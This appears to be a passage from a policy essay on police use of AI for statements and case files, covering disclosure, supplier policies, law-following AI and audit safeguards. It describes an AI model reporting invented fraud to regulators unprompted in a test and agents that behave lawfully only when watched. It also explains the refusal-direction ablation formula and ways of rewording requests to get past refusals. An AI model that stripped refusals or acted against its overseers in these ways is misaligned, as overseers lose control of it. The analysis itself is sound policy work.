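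| System | Unsupported events | Speech with a wrong or missing speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

If each event has an independent 13.6% chance of being unsupported, a list of ten has a 77% chance of containing at least one unsupported event (1 − 0.864¹⁰). Errors about who spoke may be even more dangerous, because the software could attribute another man's threat to the suspect. All four systems did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, which are common when an arrest turns violent.

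The sample was small, and most of the clips came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. A separate AI model judged whether the footage supported each event, although it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 test events. Police have not used the researchers' system, and newer models may do better.

The imbalance that Mustafa and Husain describe exists whatever the exact error rates are. The police hold the footage, the AI's output and the logs, while defendants see them only through disclosure. To contest an entry, a defendant must know that AI produced it, which seconds of video it refers to, which model wrote it and how often that model is wrong in similar conditions. A police force with this software could search thousands of hours of video for moments that help its case, while a defence lawyer watches one file at normal speed. Giving the defence the full footage and use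 of the same software would narrow the gap, but would not help when an officer chose not to record an encounter.

### Guilty pleas, cost and appeals

Most American defendants plead guilty and never test the evidence, so challenges at trial would miss most slanted files. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the US Constitution does not require prosecutors, before a guilty plea, to disclose material that merely damages a witness's credibility. An AI prompt that shows an officer slanting a statement could fall into that category. *Law Enforcement Use of AI* (Fritsch, 2025) notes that information police prepare with AI can influence an accused person's decision to plead guilty.

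The Post Office used a theft charge to put pressure on Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the charge after she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting, repay the alleged shortfall and not blame Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which her lawyers could have challenged Horizon. Prosecutors should therefore have to disclose any use of AI, including the prompts and drafts, before they accept a plea.

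Cost also stops many challenges. The 555 sub-postmasters settled their civil claim for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them only about £12 million to share. NACDL points out that public defenders regularly face budget crises and may not be able to hire an expert for every case. Some checks take much less time than others. Reading TrueAllele's code at ten lines an hour would take one person about eight years, but anyone can compare a witness statement with the recorded interview in a few hours.

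A defendant also cannot ask for a record without knowing that it exists. If an officer used a chatbot on his own phone, the prosecution's list of unused material will not include it, and a judge will have nothing to order disclosed. A signed declaration in every case file of whether AI was used would at least give the defence a specific claim to test.

Even proof of an abuse may not change the result on appeal. John Brady won only a new hearing on his sentence, and Gibson's sentence stood because the judge had relied on genuine facts. It would be hard to justify freeing a guilty man because an officer embellished a true statement. But if the worst a court does with a slanted document is disregard it, an officer risks nothing in court by submitting one.

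English courts can stop a prosecution as an abuse of process when official conduct makes the trial an affront to justice, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The Court of Appeal relied on this ground in the Post Office cases. Judges rarely do this because it can deny a victim any verdict. If an officer produced a slanted victim statement, a court could instead exclude the whole document, including the true parts, and let a different officer take a new statement on camera. The victim would still be heard, and the prosecution would gain nothing from the first officer's work.

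## Limits set by the company that supplies the AI

If a police force uses a chatbot that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may have a copy of any prompt the police withhold from the court. The supplier can also forbid certain uses in its contract and train its model to refuse them. The police cannot easily undo these measures, because the supplier writes the standard terms, trains the model and runs the servers.

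### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar anyone from using its services for police, intelligence or national security work "without our review and approval". OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which also cover law enforcement, list uses the company will not support even for approved customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The table uses the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services.

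| Company | Police use | False evidence | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Needs the company's approval | No use "to fabricate, manipulate, or falsely substantiate evidence" | No "mass domestic surveillance" |
| Anthropic | Models may not "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes" | No clause on evidence, but bans on falsified documents and misleading information about a person | No tracking of people without their consent, including in police investigations |
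| Microsoft | No face recognition for American state or local police | No use "to deceive or intentionally misinform" in ways that cause harm | No "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment" |

These rules might not cover a case like *Gibson*, in which an officer had Copilot slant a victim's statement without inventing the main facts. OpenAI's word "manipulate" describes what he did, but it appears in a paragraph on mass domestic surveillance, so a police force could argue that the clause does not apply to one statement in one case. Anthropic's ban on suggesting decisions would bar a chatbot from recommending a charge, but probably not from writing a statement. Microsoft's code does not specify whether it applies to Copilot.

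OpenAI and Anthropic also allow exceptions. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, and Anthropic can agree different restrictions with a government customer if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. Some flexibility is sensible, but it means a defence lawyer cannot tell from the public policy what a particular police force has agreed to. The accused is also not a party to the contract, so generally cannot enforce it.

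The rules have some effect. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes a report that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a police force that pays for its service.

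A supplier also has to know who is using its model. An officer with a personal account looks like any other customer. When police buy a product such as Draft One, the model's supplier may deal only with the product's maker.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers train models on examples of good and bad answers so that they learn to decline certain requests, even if the user's contract allows them. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) publicly describes how OpenAI's models should behave. It ranks instructions by authority, and no customer can override the top-level rules. The company's red lines rule out helping with "persecution or mass surveillance".

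In one example in the spec, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse, even though the claim may be genuine. It should presumably also refuse to forge a witness's signature. But the spec also tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and a request for a moving account of a crime is usually innocent. A model that refused all such requests could not help victims describe what happened to them.

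OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier edition and found that the red lines were unchanged but the description of the top-level rules put more emphasis on violations of the law.

A written aim does not guarantee that a model will refuse. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, in tasks involving dice rolls and tax, language models followed instructions to cheat on someone's behalf much more often than people did. Specific prohibitions reduced the cheating more than general reminders about ethics. The models tested are now old, and misreporting a dice roll is very different from slanting a witness statement.

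*Gibson* is more relevant to the question, but it is a single case involving one version of Copilot. In a proper test, researchers would give each model the same recorded interview and a series of requests, ranging from a neutral summary to an invented threat. They would then count the refusals and check every sentence the models wrote against the recording.

They would also have to reword the requests, because an officer can keep trying. If a model refuses an improper request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, an officer who tries ten versions has a 40% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Refusal training also cannot help if the officer pastes in a transcript he has already doctored and asks for an accurate summary.

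### The supplier's own records

The supplier might see ten refused requests in a row, which would look suspicious to anyone. In the deterrence model, the supplier's copy of the conversation raises k, the probability that the record survives, because the police cannot delete that copy themselves.

The supplier's copy may not last long enough to help a defendant. A supplier may keep a business customer's prompts for only a few weeks, and some customers can arrange for it to store none. On a classified network, the supplier may see nothing. A supplier that sells mainly to police also has a commercial reason to keep less. Axon, for example, chose not to save drafts.

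Outsiders may struggle to get the user data that the company still holds. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2025) says it tells users before handing over their information, unless the law forbids telling them or the circumstances are exceptional. This protects ordinary people from secret searches, but it could also warn a dishonest officer that investigators are looking at his account. Defence lawyers may have less access than investigators. Several American courts have held that a 1986 privacy law stops online services from giving defence lawyers the contents of users' messages, though how far that law covers chatbots is unsettled.

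It would help with the short retention periods if a court ordered the records preserved as soon as someone disputed a statement. It would be better if the contract required the supplier to send a copy of them to an outside body from the start.

### AI that follows the law against orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger limit on AI agents than company policy. These agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer as competently as a human expert. An agent would serve its user only within the law and would refuse illegal orders. It would have legal duties of its own, drawn from a broad set of laws that includes the core of criminal and constitutional law.

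In police work, such an agent would refuse to add an invented threat to a statement, delete a log that the law requires the force to keep, or produce a disclosure list that omits a message helpful to the accused. A chatbot that only writes text could make the first refusal, but the other two become more important as police give AI systems access to their files.

Older proposals for law-abiding software translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read and reason about laws in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant statute and court rulings, compare them with the task and estimate whether a court would find the act illegal. It could then refuse to commit clear crimes and send doubtful cases to a lawyer.

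*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. This matters most where officials who break the law are rarely punished, as is the case with American prosecutors. Officials have also usually needed clerks, analysts and junior officers to help them abuse their power, and any of these people might refuse. Replacing them with obedient software would remove that check.

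An agent will sometimes misread the law or the facts and wrongly refuse a task. If it refuses to write a statement, the harm is small because the officer can write it himself. But if it refuses to trace a kidnapped child's phone, the child could die. A force could let a named supervisor override refusals in emergencies, provided that the log records each override and an outsider reviews it.

Another difficulty is that many crimes depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that this concept does not transfer easily to AI systems. Perverting the course of justice, for instance, requires intent, and it is unclear what that would mean for a program. An AI agent could avoid the problem by asking whether a human officer who knew the same facts would be committing a crime by taking the same action.

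*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts much of the legal argument but doubts that training can produce lasting obedience to the law. An agent might behave lawfully in tests and then break the rules when less closely supervised. This is a serious objection, and the best available answer is to keep checking the agent's real work.

The proposal also gives little protection where the abuse is legal. American police may generally lie to suspects about evidence, so an agent that only followed the law could script such lies for a detective in Texas but would have to refuse the same request in Germany. In Xinjiang, obeying the authorities' rules could mean helping with mass detention. A supplier can set stricter limits, but it would then be applying its own rules as well as the law.

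Critics of supplier limits object that private companies should not decide what an elected government may do. This objection is weaker against law-following AI than against company policy, because legislatures and courts make the rules and can change them. Companies would still decide how to train the model to interpret those rules, so a government needs a quick way to challenge a mistaken refusal in court. The idea is also at an early stage, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only "plausibly desirable".

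### Models that report wrongdoing

If a model refuses to fabricate evidence, the officer can still write a false statement himself. The model could do more by reporting the request to a court, a regulator or a journalist. The argument for this is strongest where the agency operating the model controls every other record, because the model's report may be the only way anyone beyond the officer and his associates learns of the request.

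In a test Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was given email access and told to act boldly, and it wrote to American regulators about falsified drug-trial data. The fraud was invented for the test, which the model could not reliably detect. A police trainer who makes up a corruption case for a class could trigger the same response.

False reports could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose officers make 100,000 requests in a month and 20 involve fabrication. If a model reported 90% of the fabrications and 0.5% of the honest requests, it would send 18 true reports and about 500 false ones. Some false reports would name innocent officers, and others might expose informants or live investigations.

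Companies have mostly decided against having their models report wrongdoing on their own. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI barred its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gave whistleblowing as an example. Mowshowitz found the 2026 edition similar overall, but this clause may have changed. OpenAI's staff may refer a case to law enforcement after reviewing it, but only if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A police officer's slanted statement would rarely qualify, and if it did, OpenAI might refer it to the officer's own force.

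Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, was more open in principle to unauthorised whistleblowing by the model. It still ruled this out for the time being, because Anthropic thought that Claude's judgement was not good enough and that society had no arrangements for handling such reports.

A legislature could create those arrangements. The model would mark a suspicious request in a log that an external overseer reads, and every officer would know this in advance. One person could read the 518 reports in the example in a little over two working weeks, at ten minutes each. The overseer could check them against the recordings without exposing anyone's name, and a false alarm would do little harm.

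### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A powerful customer may reject a supplier's limits, as the Pentagon did in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the background from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

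On 3 March Hegseth formally decided that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". He based the decision on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky products from its supply chain. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's case is partly that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and partly that commanders do not want a company to add its own restrictions to a tool they depend on. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

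A federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

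On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

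The Pentagon is right to worry about reliability, since no army would want a supplier to be able to switch off its software during a battle. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not obviously justify labelling the company a security risk. The ruling is also a problem for anyone who hopes suppliers will restrain governments, because a supplier can enforce its limits only if it can influence how its model behaves, and the court treated that influence as grounds for exclusion.

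Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon can still use other companies' models. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) says its own agreement with the department rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. So the government may accept limits from one supplier that resemble those it rejected from another, although the exact wording and the power to enforce it matter more than the subjects the limits cover.

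A local police force has much less power over a large AI company than the Pentagon, and cannot label the company a national security risk. Suppliers may therefore find it easier to refuse a police chief than a defence secretary. The chief can still take the contract elsewhere, and a small company that sells only to police may not be able to afford to lose it.

### Models the police can run themselves

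A police force can also run a model on its own computers instead of a supplier's servers. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. The developer then doesn't see the prompts and cannot suspend the user. The licence may forbid abuse, but the developer is unlikely to discover a breach.

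Users can also remove the model's training to refuse. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for harmful and harmless requests, and the difference gave them a direction associated with refusal. If x is the model's list for a request and r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced x with

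x′ = x − (x · r)r.

This subtracts the part of x that points towards refusal. In two dimensions, for example, if x is (4, 3) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then x · r is 4.8 and x′ is (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along r. After this change, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Someone with modest technical skills can do this, and people already share altered models online.

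The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, and running them takes equipment and staff. That gap might deter an intelligence agency that needs the most capable system, but a weaker model is enough to slant a victim's statement.

Police also have good reasons to run their own models. This keeps informants' names and victims' interviews away from an outside company, and a force can keep the same version for years, which makes an old result easier to reproduce. A ban on open-weight models would remove these benefits and be hard to enforce against an officer with a private laptop. The law should instead require the police themselves to keep prompts and drafts and to send copies outside the force, whichever model they use.

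## The safeguards applied to an AI tool that prepares case files

Police.AI, the national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, is developing a tool that prepares and quality-checks case files, the bundles of evidence and forms that officers send to prosecutors. The NPCC, the council of police chiefs, announced in June 2026 that pilots would begin that year, before a national rollout in 2027. In the factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the government expects individual forces to host most AI models, so a force may well hold the only record of what its officers ask the tool. The government also leaves each chief officer to decide whether to use a tool, and Police.AI will not judge whether that use is ethical.

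Police forces need an approved tool. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that several forces had begun using commercial products for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them, which prompted Police.AI to call for a pause.

### What goes in and what comes out

The police chiefs' launch statement describes the national tool in a couple of sentences. A prototype built for South Yorkshire Police gives a better idea of what such a tool can do, although neither the force nor its supplier describes it as the national version.

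The prototype takes in a case, including interviews and witness statements, from the force's records system. It writes short and long summaries, lists the people involved and their roles, and builds a timeline. It compares the evidence with the points to prove (the facts the prosecution must establish for a particular offence) and lists inconsistencies between documents. Officers can also ask it questions in ordinary language, or have it review their own witness statements and suggest where to add detail.

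*Building an AI Assistant to Halve Police Case File Prep Time*, by the supplier, Fuzzy Labs, explains that the prototype uses a small OpenAI model inside the force's own Microsoft cloud account, and that no case data leaves that account. This protects victims' information, but it also means the supplier probably has no copy of an officer's prompts. South Yorkshire Police describe the AI as open-source, but Fuzzy Labs applies that term only to the software around the model.

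An officer uses the AI tool's output to build the case file, and a supervisor should check the file before a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect. The defence and the court later see parts of the file. *Joint case building by the police and Crown Prosecution Service* (2025), a report by the prosecution and police inspectorates, HMCPSI and HMICFRS, found inexperience among officers, supervisors and prosecutors. Officers commonly had 25 to 30 investigations each. In 28.3% of the 120 cases the inspectors examined, the officer in charge had changed since the case was first allocated. An officer who inherits a case may know it mainly through the AI's summary, and so may the prosecutor.

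The main benefit claimed for the tool is that it saves time. South Yorkshire Police estimate that a more developed version could halve the time officers spend preparing files, but neither they nor Fuzzy Labs give timings from real cases. In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (2026), the government of the time expected Police.AI's work as a whole to free 6 million hours of police time a year by 2028. It also quoted an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided to take no further.

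The government also hopes that faster work on evidence will lead to more early guilty pleas, which spare victims a trial but can leave a slanted summary unchallenged.

### Where an officer could slant, invent or omit

| Stage | What a dishonest officer could do | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the material | Omit an interview or message that helps the suspect | Custody, phone and exhibit records showing everything the police hold |
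| Preparing the sources | Invent a remark in a transcript before loading it | The original recording |
| Asking the question | Slant the summary by requesting the strongest case | The prompt log |
| Choosing a draft | Slant it by asking repeatedly and keeping the most damaging answer | All the drafts |
| Reading the tool's warnings | Omit a contradiction it found, or invent a fact to fill a gap | Its stored answers, compared with the finished file |
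| Editing | Slant or invent in the final text | The record of edits |
| Sending the file | Omit a document and blame a technical fault | A record of each transfer |

The warnings create an opportunity for misuse that a simple report-writing program does not. A list of points not yet proved helps officers decide what to investigate next, but a dishonest officer could use it to decide which fact to invent. The warnings can also help to prove concealment. If the tool reports that a witness has contradicted herself and the officer leaves this out of the file, the log shows that the contradiction was on his screen.

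Anyone who withholds material can already blame a technical fault. The inspectors heard of witness statements that arrived blank and of links to footage that worked for the police but not for prosecutors. The main connection between police and prosecution computers could not carry documents larger than one megabyte, or four megabytes in some forces. A prosecutor who cannot open an interview recording may have to rely on the summary, and has little reason to suspect that anyone withheld the recording.

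The tool's own quality check is unlikely to catch a slanted file. *Case File Quality* (2025), a notice from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime for a separate purchase by London's Metropolitan Police, describes better quality as more complete files, fewer resubmissions and compliance with prosecutors' requirements. A slanted file can satisfy all of these. Relins and Birks similarly write that in open-ended AI text, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". They cite tests in which AI-written code passed automatic checks but was often still unfit for use.

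Police.AI could make it harder for officers to slant a case file by giving them fixed commands, such as one for a neutral summary of an interview. It already plans to provide prompt guides, and the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announces a new centre through which forces will share prompts for Copilot. Officers could still type an unusual question when they needed to, but it would be marked in the log for an auditor.

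### A weak and a strong arrangement

The South Yorkshire prototype records each question, the answer and the model version. That is better than Draft One, which does not store what officers type into it. But the log stays in the force's own cloud account. If the force also chooses which files to review and investigates its own officers, it controls every step between an officer's abuse of the tool and any punishment.

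The table compares that weak arrangement with one that combines the stronger safeguards, using assumed values for the four probabilities in the deterrence model.

| Step | Who controls it in the weak arrangement | Who controls it in the strong arrangement | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording (r) | The force chooses what the tool logs | The law specifies what the tool logs | 0.3 | 0.8 |
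| Keeping (k) | The force's own administrators | An outside body, which receives an encrypted copy within minutes | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Viewing (v) | The force, which picks the files for review | An outside auditor, who draws files at random, and defence lawyers, who receive the AI record automatically | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Acting (a) | The force's standards department | An overseer whom neither the force nor a minister can dismiss | 0.3 | 0.6 |

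In the strong arrangement, an independent laboratory can also examine the original recordings and submit invented cases to test how officers use the tool. Officers sign a declaration of any AI use not recorded in the log.

England and Wales fall between the two. Forces must refer some serious allegations to the police complaints watchdog, and prosecutors are separate from the police. But nobody outside a force routinely receives its prompt logs or compares a random sample of AI-written files with the recordings.

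Automatic disclosure may be the easiest of the missing safeguards to introduce, because officials are already working on the rules. The inspectors reported that police and prosecutors were developing a joint framework for disclosure in cases involving AI. The Law Gazette reported that the Court of Appeal has since ruled on *R v FGD*, the case in which a complainant had used AI to prepare for court. The court suggested that the police, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules should regulate AI in criminal proceedings.

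Another national project, the Digital Case File, will stop officers from sending a file to prosecutors until they have completed certain fields. One of those fields could record whether anyone used AI, and the software could attach the log automatically. The government has also agreed to set up a forum on disclosure technology, with members from the police, judiciary, prosecution and government. The forum should also include defence lawyers, since they are the most likely to notice what is missing.

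### The chance of catching an officer who slants ten files

The single-act model understates the risk to an officer who does the same thing repeatedly. If he slants m files, the chance that someone discovers at least one and acts on it is

P = a × (1 − (1 − r × k × v)^m).

The product r × k × v is the chance that an outsider recognises the abuse in any one file. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of missing the abuse in that file, and raising the result to the power m gives the chance of missing it in all m files. The factor a appears only once because the overseer decides whether to act against the officer, not against each file.

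For ten slanted files, the two arrangements give:

- Weak: 0.3 × (1 − 0.9985¹⁰) ≈ 0.4%
- Strong: 0.6 × (1 − 0.924¹⁰) ≈ 33%

The calculation treats each file as a fresh chance for the officer to leave a record. In practice, an officer who wants to avoid the log will probably use a private chatbot for all ten files, which Handlogten calls "the AI use most agencies can't see". The value of r then becomes the chance that he uses the official tool at all, and the formula changes to

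P = a × r × (1 − (1 − k × v)^m).

This lowers the strong result to about 30% and leaves the weak one at about 0.4%. P also cannot exceed a × r, which is 48% in the strong arrangement, however many files the officer slants. An auditor who also checks statements against interview recordings could do somewhat better.

A 30% chance of being caught may still not deter someone from slanting ten files. Ten slanted files could bring ten times the benefit of one, so the punishment would have to outweigh the benefit of a single file more than 33 times over. Dismissal or prison might well be severe enough. Under the weak arrangement, the punishment would have to outweigh that benefit more than 2,200 times over, and no realistic punishment is that severe.

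Because the inputs are assumed, the results are useful for comparing safeguards but do not predict how many dishonest officers a force would catch.

### Which safeguard to improve first

The next table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time. It uses the formula for an officer who avoids the log either for every file or for none.

| Factor | Weak arrangement (0.4%) with only this factor made strong | Strong arrangement (30%) with only this factor made weak |
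|---|---|---|
| Recording (r) | 1.2% | 11% |
| Keeping (k) | 0.8% | 19% |
| Viewing (v) | 3.6% | 4% |
| Acting (a) | 0.9% | 15% |

A random external sample and automatic disclosure should come first because outside viewing makes the biggest difference in both directions, partly because v has the most room to improve, from 1% to 10%. Doubling any one of the four factors in the weak arrangement would roughly double the result. A force that already has outside auditors but deletes most of its logs should start by keeping more logs.

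With every other factor at its weak value, outside viewing raises the chance of detection to only 3.6%. A government that introduced audits but left the rest to the police force would still catch very few dishonest officers.

Once the strong arrangement is fully in place, more auditing brings diminishing returns. Doubling v to 0.2 raises P from 30% to 42%, but a further increase to 0.3 adds only four percentage points. Raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 would take P from 30% to 45% without more auditing. Ten slanted files may also make action more likely, because a pattern is harder for an officer to explain as a mistake than a single file is.

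### What the safeguards cost

Checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason for using the tool. Suppose a file takes eight hours to prepare by hand and the tool saves four. These figures are also invented, because the public accounts include no measurements.

| Task | Average time per file |
|---|---|
| An officer checks every claim against its source | 2 hours |
| A prosecutor and a defence lawyer each spend half an hour on the AI record | 1 hour |
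| An outside auditor spends two hours on each file in a 5% sample | 6 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The safeguards would take up more than three-quarters of the time saved. If the tool saved only two hours per file, the safeguards would take more time than it saved. The pilots should therefore measure the time officers spend with the tool, including checking its output, before the government promises further savings.

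Most of this extra time goes on the officer's own check, which honest use requires anyway. In Police Professional, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne accepts that checking every significant claim reduces the benefit, but argues that it may be necessary in criminal justice. Reading a summary and finding it reasonable does not count as checking it. The officer's check does little to stop deliberate slanting. The external sample does more, and adds only six minutes per file. Software could cut the lawyers' time by highlighting where the finished file differs from the first draft.

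Delay is easier to avoid because the tool can send its log to the outside body automatically, so a force with a suspect in custody can still make an urgent charging decision on time. Auditors can read most files later, but they should review a sample within days of the charge, before the defendant has to decide whether to plead guilty. If they find a slanted statement, the case may have to wait while another officer re-interviews the witness. That delay is unfair to a truthful victim, but less unfair than a retrial years later.

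Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping full logs outside the force. A log may contain a rape victim's interview, her medical history and messages from her phone, and a second copy gives hackers and curious staff another target. Disclosing the log also adds work for police, who already spend a great deal of time removing personal information from files before sending them to prosecutors.

Several precautions would reduce the risk. The log could refer to the victim's interview by a file number and a hash instead of copying the text, provided that the original recording is also stored safely outside the force. The outside body could hold the encrypted copy while a court held the key, so that auditors could open only the files they had drawn for audit. Defence lawyers could receive the prompts and drafts with irrelevant private details removed, under the same restrictions as other sensitive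 evidence. The outside body should delete its copy when the force may lawfully delete the case file. Some risk would remain, and victims should know about the log before they give a statement.

### An intelligence agency without a defence lawyer

An intelligence agency could use a similar tool to summarise intercepted messages or draft an application for a warrant. An officer could abuse it in much the same ways, by leaving out a message that made the target look innocent, asking for the most alarming summary or ignoring a contradiction. A minister or a judge would read the application instead of a prosecutor, and the target would usually never see it.

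The strong arrangement would therefore lose automatic disclosure to the defence. Suppose its 10% chance of viewing comes from auditors and defence lawyers. Auditors read 5% of files and recognise nine slants in ten, which gives 4.5%, and defence lawyers independently recognise 6%. Together they give 1 − 0.955 × 0.94, or about 10%. Without the lawyers, v falls to 4.5% and the chance of catching an officer who slants ten files drops from 30% to 17%. To compensate, the auditors would have to read about 11% of the files instead of 5%.

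Inspectors would also need to compare each application with the raw intelligence behind it. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office is the natural body to do this, since its inspectors already have access to agency systems. It could hold the outside copy of the log in a secure facility, leaving out any intercepted messages that the agency has a duty to delete. The judge considering a warrant application should also receive the prompts and any contradictions the tool found. In difficult cases, a security-cleared lawyer could argue against the agency on the target's behalf, as special advocates already do in Britain for people excluded from some closed hearings.

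These changes replace some of the defence lawyer's work. But if an intelligence agency shuts out its overseer, both v and a could fall to zero. In a police case, a defence lawyer may still find the slanted statement even if the force's auditor loses access to the logs.
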